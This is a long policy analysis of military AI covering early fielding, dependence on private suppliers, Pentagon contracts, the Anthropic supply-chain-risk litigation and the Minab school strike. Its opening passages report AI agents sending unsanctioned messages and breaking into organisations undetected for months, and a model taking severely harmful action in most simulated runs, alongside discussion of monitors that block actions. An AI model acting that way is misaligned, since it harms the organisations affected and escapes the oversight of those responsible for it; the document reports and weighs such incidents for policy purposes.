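A good argument for fielding these systems sooner is that use produces evidence quickly. A force handling 342 targets a day would collect 3,000 real cases in nine days, under conditions no test range can reproduce. Delay can also keep a worse model in service. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Richard and colleagues agree that some evidence can come only from use, such as how an agent's memory changes over months. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the approved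 system and feeding it a sample of the same inputs, so that testers can see when the fielded system starts to behave differently. They also want test evidence to have an expiry date and a named owner, so that someone would have to keep renewing the approval.

But the 3,000 cases count as evidence only if someone finds out what was hit, which is often difficult after a strike. Monitoring can also be slow. OpenAI's agents left their first unsanctioned message on 12 May, and some staff noticed such activity later that month, but the security alert that exposed the full problem came on 19 July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic says its newest monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, though Anthropic already knew what to look for. The Government Accountability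 Office's survey suggests that some military AI projects may have no continuous monitoring.

Fielding a system early therefore makes most sense where a force can notice and reverse its mistakes. An agent could draft options alongside a human staff for several months while officers compare the two sets. If the agent does well, the commander could let it move drones within a zone that separate software enforces, and suspend that permission after each model update until testers have repeated the trials. A badly placed drone may lose an hour of video, but monitoring can't reverse a strike on the wrong building, so a force needs much stronger evidence before it fields a system with permission to attack.

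## What do private firms supply, and how dependent on them are armed forces?

An armed force needs access to the software to repeat its trials after an update or return to an earlier version. For much military AI, a private company controls that access. The products fall into five layers, and the table shows who usually controls each one, although a contract can change this.

| Layer | Who updates and repairs it | What the force can inspect | Who can switch it off |
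|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (data centres) | The cloud company | Its own data and security settings | The force or the company |
| Models | The developer | The model's answers, but rarely its inner workings | The force, and the developer if it hosts the model |
| Integration software | The integrator | The data it supplied, and sometimes how the software classifies them | The force, and the integrator if a licence ends |
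| Weapons | The maker, or the force if it bought the repair data | The hardware, and the code if the contract allows | The crew, while a link works |
| Communications | The network operator | Its own terminals | The operator, even during an operation |

How hard a firm's products would be to replace is a better guide to armed forces' dependence on it than how much they spend. Palantir and Anduril earned $903 million and $912 million from defence in 2025, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University. Together, that is less than 0.2 per cent of a US defence budget of about $1 trillion.

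Weapon makers can be the easiest suppliers to replace. In 2018 the US Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that show soldiers AI-generated information. Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, and the Army moved the contract to Anduril (Toh and Ayoub, *The Business of Military AI*, 2026). Keeping equipment working can be harder. Toh and Ayoub also report that autonomous drones sent to Ukraine by American start-ups broke down often, were difficult to fix and failed against fairly basic jamming.

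Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon share a 2022 Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Having four suppliers helps mainly before a system is built, because moving it between their data centres afterwards is harder. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) describes a US Navy cloud that can't leave Microsoft's service without a rebuild. It also notes that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the armed forces, although public money paid for its development. Communications may be the hardest service to replace in the field, because few companies run satellite networks as large as SpaceX's Starlink.

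### The 2025 contracts

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to develop "agentic AI workflows". The announcement didn't specify the missions. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers later obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including warfighting, automated decision-making, intelligence and logistics. Those prototypes became the basis for the tools now on classified networks.

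The agreements cover more than software. The department may give the companies test data, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on its AI strategy, forecast how the technology will develop and join staff in simulated crises. Google was also to brief officials on how adversaries use AI and teach seminars on responsible use.

The companies must also forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that such forecasts tend to favour speculative dangers over documented ones. Developers know their models best, but after the break-ins of 2026 the department also needs testers who don't work for them. Jack Shanahan, who led an earlier Pentagon AI office, told DefenseScoop that officials should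 have said plainly that they would work with the four companies to understand how the companies test their models.

OpenAI's engineers may work inside military headquarters. A contract amendment dated 27 February 2026 says the company will embed them to help government staff install and use its system, and allows them to be deployed to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. An essay defending the deal, *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, presents them as one safeguard against misuse, though a reader of the essay questions relying on technical safeguards without legal backing. The engineers might notice misuse, but they would also be helping their customer get the most out of the product. The papers do not show what any engineer has done in a headquarters.

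The government blacked out the descriptions of products added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had yet to release their agreements for classified networks, which could contain one.

### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

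Developers train models to refuse some requests. The public version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for drone strikes. In one version of its contract with the Pentagon, labelled P00003, OpenAI promises "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

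OpenAI replied that this was the department's draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after reporters had contacted OpenAI, and said days afterwards that the document wasn't final. Another document shows that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 on 6 February, but doesn't show what that version contained. Neither party gave the final text to The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright.

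OpenAI's own account therefore supports the claim that the department asked for such a model. It hasn't been proven that OpenAI agreed. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means few safeguards or none, but it could also mean removing refusals that would make the model useless to a targeting staff. The denials concern only the contract's wording, so they don't show how often the delivered models refuse military requests. The February amendment has a section with the same heading, but that section's text is blacked out.

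### Why suppliers are hard to replace

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires during training, which determine its answers. Most frontier developers keep them secret, because anyone with a copy could run the model. Without the weights, a force can't retrain the model on its own or move it to other computers when a contract ends. Some developers publish their weights, as Nvidia does with Nemotron. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, named Nemotron as one of the models now in use at the Pentagon and argued that institutions should control the weights when they need to, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. A force with the weights still needs people who can retrain and test the model, because the weights alone aren't enough to understand its behaviour.

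Armed forces can also depend on suppliers for the definitions that organise their data. A command platform uses a set of definitions, called an ontology, to sort incoming reports into categories such as "threat" or "ready unit". In *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield*, Kamien (2026) argues that suppliers own these definitions and can change them without notice. Suppose the software's warning level was set for one adversary, and another moves its troops in a way that an experienced analyst recognises as preparation for an attack. The software would give no warning, and the analyst couldn't show the commander which assumption was wrong because the definitions are secret.

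US law requires major weapons programmes to use open interfaces, so that products from different companies can exchange data. But Kamien points out that those products may still define the same term differently. On one platform, "ready" might mean that a brigade can leave within 72 hours, and on another that it has enough fuel. The platforms could exchange the word without triggering an error. A force that changes platforms must therefore translate years of records as well as copy them. Kamien runs a company that sells intelligence software, and he gives no case in which a supplier's change of definition led to a bad decision. Even so, his proposal that the government own the definitions would be useful, because it would make any platform easier to replace. Congress has ordered the department to set common standards, but the command platforms don't yet follow them.

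Engineers who understand both the models and military operations are scarce. Toh and Mullins trace part of the shortage to the late 1970s, when the US government began to outsource technology development and lost much of its ability to build and maintain weapons. Embedded engineers fill the gap temporarily, but if they do the work instead of teaching staff to do it, the headquarters will need them again at the next update.

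Secure computing capacity is also limited, and a new model supplier doesn't add any. An armed force that signs a contract with another developer may still use the same cloud company and the same make of chip.

### Several models, one integrator

Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks until the company's dispute with the government in early 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said that relying on one model had been a mistake, "independent of whether we had a dispute". He reasoned that any single developer could fall behind its rivals, leaving troops with a worse tool (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

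The department responded by adding suppliers. In May it announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on classified networks, as DW reported. The seven were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and the start-up Reflection. Oracle soon joined them. A Pentagon official told the Miami Herald that some of the companies had not yet signed formal contracts. Several of the eight mainly provide chips or data centres rather than frontier models. In a letter to the defence secretary, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, pointed out that Reflection had not publicly released a model when the deals were announced, and complained that Congress had not seen the terms (Warren, 2026).

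Replacing Claude was possible but slow. President Trump's order in late February gave agencies six months. On 10 September Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, including all of Maven. In October Sankar said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Two weeks later Toh and Mullins wrote that it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, but he was defending the decision to drop Anthropic, and neither he nor Sankar offered test results. Still, the move shows that the platform can keep running after one developer withdraws.

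The policy has done nothing comparable for the platform itself. Maven lets staff exchange one model for another, so each new model makes Palantir's platform more useful. Replacing Palantir would mean reconnecting Maven's data sources and retraining everyone who uses it. The department had planned to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the system through 2029, according to Toh and Ayoub, but its budget request for 2027 alone includes more than $1.5 billion to widen access, as DefenseScoop (2026) reports. A March memo made Maven a programme of record, which gives it stable long-term funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

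Palantir wins much of its federal work without rival bids. In an August memo, the Pentagon directed up to $243.9 million to the company without competition and told defence agencies to look for further uses for its software. Wakeman's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026) reports that the memo didn't include the justification that such purchases require. The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir* reports that agencies across the government have committed $3.2 billion to the company since 2024, about half of it through contracts for which nobody else bid. Awarding a contract without competition can be reasonable if no other product works as well, but officials then have less evidence that none does.

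The largest published sums are ceilings that the Army is not obliged to reach. They are $10 billion for Palantir's ten-year Army agreement and $20 billion for Anduril's. Anduril's president said of his company's deal, "There's no money attached to it", according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026).

### Ukraine, Europe and China

Ukraine spreads its drone purchases across many small companies. A last-stage guidance module is cheap and runs on the drone rather than in a distant data centre, so a brigade that dislikes one company's module can try another's. Ukraine also has battlefield data that suppliers want. In ChinaTalk's *Data is the Hard Part*, an interview sponsored by Accenture, the consultancy's Bharat Patel credits the country's progress in autonomy to years of collecting and labelling such data. Early Project Maven, by contrast,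 struggled because much of its footage didn't contain the targets its models were supposed to find. A government that keeps control of its data can offer it to competing developers. Ukraine still depends on outside suppliers in other areas, above all on Starlink for communications and on foreign factories for drone parts.

European governments are trying to build up their own suppliers. The best known is Helsing, a German company founded in 2021, which makes the HX-2 attack drone and AI software for combat aircraft. NATO, however, bought its version of Maven from the American company Palantir. A European supplier is less exposed to a change of policy in Washington, but it can still keep its code secret, so its customers need the same rights to inspect and repair as American customers do.

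China's armed forces also buy from private companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied Chinese military AI contract notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes remained the leading suppliers, but most organisations that won more than one contract were companies that reported no state ownership. The notices leave out secret purchases, so the real balance could differ. Chinese companies are much less able than American ones to refuse the state, which reduces the risk that a supplier will withdraw but doesn't give the army the skill to maintain what it buys.

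### What is new

Armed forces depended on manufacturers long before AI. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Trope, 2026) cites a 2006 audit which found that the US Army and Air Force lacked the rights to technical data for aircraft including the C-17, F-22 and C-130J. This limited their choice of who could maintain the aircraft. Aircraft makers have also long sent technicians to military bases, and private military companies have supplied guards, drivers and sometimes fighters. A government can replace such a company with soldiers if it has enough of them.

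With AI, armed forces also depend on the product behaving consistently from month to month. If an F-22's maker misses an update, the jet flies much as before and can keep flying until parts run out. A command agent may rank targets differently after its developer changes the model, and the headquarters may have no way to trace the cause. Frontier developers also earn most of their income from civilian customers, so unlike most traditional weapon makers, they can afford to lose the military as a client.

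Older contracts offered some protection against a supplier's sudden departure. Standard federal rules require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is settled. Trope suggests this may be one reason Google didn't abandon Project Maven outright when its staff protested, but instead sought no further contracts. The faster agreements the Pentagon now favours for technology purchases fall outside those rules, so the duty to continue exists only if the parties write it in. An expert quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) warned that such agreements also make favouritism easier.

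### Speed, talent and cost

Supporters of private supply point first to the record of software built by government. The Defense Intelligence Agency has spent eight years building its own database system, MARS, to replace one from the Cold War. In 2026 Palantir filed a protest arguing that the agency was wasting money and breaking the law by refusing to consider a commercial product, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Palantir wants the work, so its view of the system's quality is not independent, but eight years is a long time for software. By contrast, in September 2026 Palantir won an Army competition, run in six weeks, for a programme to replace nine old ammunition-management systems.

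Private companies can also hire AI researchers whom a government would struggle to recruit, and civilian customers pay most of the cost of training a frontier model. Sankar claims that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If so, the saving in labour is large, but it leaves about 14 seconds of planning for each strike, which is a reason to ask what the larger team used to check.

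Evidence that reliance saves money overall is weaker. The Army says its large agreements make buying cheaper, and merging 75 Palantir contracts into one probably cuts paperwork. But Toh and Mullins note that earlier outsourcing was also supposed to lower costs, and costs didn't fall as the defence industry shrank to a few dominant companies. They would have the military keep buying commercial technology while the government rebuilds its ability to develop, maintain and oversee key parts of its AI infrastructure, especially the data, and accepts higher costs at the start. Keeping control of the data makes sense because a force can buy a better model next year far more easily than it can recover a decade of records from a platform it doesn't own.

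## Can a supplier limit how an armed force uses its AI?

A supplier can limit what its military customer does with its AI, but usually only until the customer finds another supplier. It can set usage restrictions by contract, by training the model to refuse prohibited uses, or both. It can also withhold updates or end the service.

| Means | When it takes effect | What the supplier needs to know | Main weakness |
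|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | When the customer chooses to obey it | How the customer uses the product | A breach may stay secret |
| Training the model to refuse | At the moment of the request | Nothing, because the model reacts to the request itself | The model can't see what people do with its answers |
| Withholding updates | Months later, as rival models improve | Nothing about particular uses | The old model keeps working |
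| Ending service | At once, if the supplier runs the service | Enough to justify the step | It fails if the customer runs its own copy |

Refusal training suits some limits better than others. A model can recognise a request for a nerve-agent recipe. But if a program sends it a drone image and asks whether the vehicle is a rocket launcher, the request looks the same whether an officer will study the answer or a weapon will use it to fire. A ban on use in autonomous weapons therefore depends mostly on the contract.

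### Starlink and Microsoft

SpaceX can tell where a Starlink terminal is and how fast it is moving. This lets the company cut off service in an area or guess that a terminal is mounted on a drone, but not read encrypted orders.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive drone boats toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and they lost their Starlink connection near the coast. Coverage had never been on around Crimea, and Elon Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it. Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, first wrote that Musk had ordered the service turned off, but later corrected this.

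Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered Starlink coverage cut in parts of the Kherson region during a Ukrainian counteroffensive that month. According to its sources, troops lost their drone video, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to encircle Russian forces stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, but its president confirmed in February 2023 that the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink.

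Microsoft had much less influence on its customer. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said it didn't look at customers' content, so it checked its own business records of the Israeli defence ministry's storage and AI use. The records supported parts of the report, and in September the company disabled some of the unit's services. By then, according to The Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands and reportedly planned to use Amazon instead. Other parts of the Israeli military remained Microsoft customers.

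### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic could not have cut off the Defense Department's use of a Claude model it had already delivered. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic handed over a finished model, and the department or its contractors ran it. The company could not see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. To alter Claude's behaviour, it would have had to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use.

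American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of versions built for national security work. By January 2026, the policy for these versions allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The department accepted those terms, gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it one of four large AI contracts.

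The trouble began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for general staff use. The department demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance that AI makes possible. For example, American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of them into profiles of individuals.

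On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every contract for AI services include the any-lawful-use term. An operation abroad that month worsened the dispute. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in the operation when speaking to a software vendor. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The record doesn't show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

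The final break took less than two weeks:

- **24 February.** Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept any lawful use. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
- **26 February.** Amodei refused publicly, and wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide such access.
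- **27 February.** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business at all with Anthropic.
- **3 March.** Hegseth signed formal determinations under two different laws. Anthropic received them the next day, a few hours apart from an email in which Michael told Amodei, "I think we are very close here."
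- **5 March.** The department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days, and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

A supply-chain risk designation is a US government finding that a supplier endangers defence systems, which allows the government to exclude the supplier's products. The government normally reserves it for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

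The armed forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after the announcement, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The 180 days ended on 1 September, and by Michael's account the move to other models was nearly finished soon afterwards.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges to a designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Its case before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco contested the other designation, made under 10 U.S.C. 3252, and the orders announced on social media.

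Lin temporarily blocked those measures on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation. Its judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in wartime procurement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The final rulings also had opposite outcomes.

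| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might that party do? | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions maliciously "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
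| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one first | Yes, a hearing afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Most of the disagreement over the designations themselves comes from the wording of the two laws. "Adversary" and "subvert" imply hostility, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin could reasonably find no hostility. But the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" more broadly. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, they took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to decline certain tasks. The majority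 had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that its motive didn't matter.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the National Law Review's summary of her opinion, a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it, so "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. Similarly, a library rule against "tearing, burning or otherwise handling" books wouldn't forbid reading them. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

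The majority answered that the law uses "manipulate" twice, and the second time it follows "surveil, deny, disrupt", words that don't always imply malice. But the dissent's worry about the consequences is well founded. The law firm points out that a software company able to cut off a customer for non-payment could also count as a risk, since it might "deny" the government access. Every AI developer shapes its model through training, so the majority's definition would cover Anthropic's competitors too. Hegseth still had to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The majority accepted his preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system, but Lin found nothing in the record to show which alternatives he had considered.

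The courts also disagreed about the facts. The D.C. Circuit wrote that Claude's restrictions had blocked government tasks more than once, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The California court described one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude during a war, but later dropped that claim. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

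The judges drew opposite conclusions about free speech from the same dates. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, so what changed in February was its refusal of the contract term, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin reasoned that the two restrictions had also existed for years without anyone calling them a security risk, so what changed was the public quarrel. The dates can't settle this, because Anthropic's final refusal was also a public statement. Lin had more direct evidence in Michael's memo of 2 March, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. But the memo also listed the contract terms, so it is evidence of mixed motives.

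The D.C. Circuit's ruling has the greater practical effect. Contractors must still keep Claude out of defence work covered by that designation, although the California injunction against the other measures also stands, according to another analysis in the National Law Review. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued, among other things, that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign suppliers into one that could reach every government contractor. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise argues that the record of Congress's debates doesn't fit the majority's dictionary definition. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.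 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed three major panel rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. By then, xAI had reportedly accepted any lawful use of its AI on classified networks.

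OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. The extracts it published allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but prohibit using them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Unlike Anthropic's restriction, this one depends on rules the department can largely rewrite, such as Directive 3000.09. If the department revised the directive to require less human judgment, OpenAI's limit would loosen too.

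After public criticism, OpenAI said the agreement would also prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentional" could still allow an agency to collect Americans' messages while watching foreigners. OpenAI also planned technical safeguards, including running the models in the cloud and assigning its own security-cleared staff. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business to OpenAI, dismissed the reported safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo. The public can't check either company's claim because the government blacked out the oversight section of OpenAI's contract.

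The Information reported in April 2026 that Google's classified agreement states that the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The agreement also reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. This wording states the parties' intentions but gives Google little to enforce if the department decides that a use is lawful and its oversight appropriate.

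### Who would notice a breach?

A supplier's restriction is of little use if nobody can tell when the customer breaks it. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitoring software could not block anything. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic didn't know whether the armed forces had used Claude in connection with the strike on the school in Minab. He said such use would not have broken either of the company's two restrictions. These covered who or what makes the final decision, and did not limit targeting mistakes when a person approves the strike.

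OpenAI may be able to see more, since its engineers can work inside military headquarters. If one of them noticed an office using the model to track protesters in an American city, secrecy rules would prevent the engineer from telling the press, and perhaps even colleagues without clearance. The engineer could go to the department's inspector general or a congressional committee, so enforcement would depend on officials rather than the company.

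The department can best detect a breach, because it can keep the prompts and the logs of what each agent did. But it has little reason to look for violations of terms it never wanted. A contract could give an inspector general or a cleared outside auditor access to the logs and require them to report violations to Congress. Neither would need to approve operations, so the audits would not slow commanders down. Microsoft learned of Unit 8200's surveillance from journalists, but a supplier can't count on such reporting when its AI runs on a classified network.

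### Should a company have a veto?

In a democracy, voters can remove a president who misuses force, but not a company's chief executive. The elected government also sees intelligence that a supplier doesn't, and is accountable if a defence fails. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a Trump-aligned think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company may decline military business but may not become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". If a model, its platform and its cloud each came with a different supplier's rules, a commander would have to satisfy all of them.

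A tool that may refuse is also hard to plan around, even if it never does. A staff that has replaced 50 planners with one person and a model can't bring the others back during an attack if the model refuses. A commander also couldn't wait for a supplier's permission during a missile attack, but Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had once expected the department to telephone for permission if it needed an exception to a restriction.

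Starlink is the best evidence for this view. Musk's refusal to enable Starlink over Crimea affected a military operation within hours, and no voter, court or legislature had a say. Ukraine had little protection against such a decision while it relied on a service that SpaceX was free to limit. In 2023 the Pentagon agreed to buy Starlink service for Ukraine, which gave the Pentagon a contract it could enforce.

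The Anthropic case supports this argument less well. The public record contains no military operation that Claude refused or Anthropic interrupted, and Anthropic had offered to help the department change suppliers. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that the company prohibited use in "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. But both courts describe a dispute over only two restrictions, and RedState, which welcomed the ruling against Anthropic, reports that the company permitted weapons development. Michael may have meant terms that Anthropic gave up during the talks. The principle that elected officials decide how to use force is also a better reason for dropping a supplier than for forbidding every military contractor to trade with it. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, but ruled that it had no authority to impose the wider boycott.

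The argument for supplier limits starts from the maker's knowledge of its product. An engineer who says a bridge can carry 20 tonnes isn't claiming command over the army that wants to drive tanks across it. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, and the break-ins that AI agents committed during tests in 2026 make his objection more credible. Those break-ins also surprised the developers, so a maker's knowledge is better as a reason for caution than as proof that a use is safe. His objection to surveillance concerns privacy and the law more than Claude's reliability, and Anthropic has no special authority on those questions.

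A company may also refuse work for moral reasons, as Google did when it gave up Project Maven in 2018. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have removed that choice. A penalty severe enough to ruin a company might also remove it. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood, yet it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A start-up with one large military customer could not afford to refuse as Anthropic did.

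When the law does not settle a question, such as how much human control autonomous weapons need, which is still open, a term allowing "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the department, and a supplier may be the only outsider able to object. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials sided with Anthropic, arguing that its position strengthens the American lead in AI, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026).

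In practice this check has been weak. Unit 8200 moved its data, and the Defense Department moved its work to other models within about seven months. Anthropic kept its own product out of uses it opposed, but the department could still pursue them with a competitor's model. A company's limits can bind an armed force only if no good substitute exists, which is also when the objection to private power is strongest. Congress could avoid the problem by writing the two restrictions into law. "Any lawful use" would then exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, whichever company supplied the model.

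## Who is answerable when an AI-assisted operation causes unlawful harm?

International law can hold states and people responsible for an unlawful strike, but not software. If an AI agent contributes to one, responsibility has to rest with the people who built, approved, ordered or operated it, or with the state they served. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is useful for working out who those people might be, although nobody has established that AI caused it.

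### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school, on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. The Trump administration at first tried to blame Iran. Weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. By 11 March a preliminary US military inquiry had found American forces responsible, according to officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026).

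There is no agreed death toll. In March, NPR reported at least 165 civilian deaths in a story carried by Michigan Public (2026), and The Intercept reported at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168, but outlets disagree about what it covers. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that 168 people died, most of them children, while a CNN story carried by KEYT reports that 168 children and 14 adults died. Later counts are lower. Bloomberg's investigation found more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 deaths to two American strikes that day, 22 of them at a sports complex in Lamerd. That leaves 156 at the school if all 22 died, but Reuters describes the 22 as killed or injured.

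The mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. It concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building. The mission also found, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, that American forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and failed to verify it adequately. It called this recklessness, which is worse than negligence because it means knowingly taking a serious risk.

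The UN fact-finding mission is not a court, and its standard of "reasonable grounds to believe" is lower than the one a criminal court would apply. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, it interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images and videos, but it did not have the Pentagon's targeting records. The US State Department rejected the findings. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

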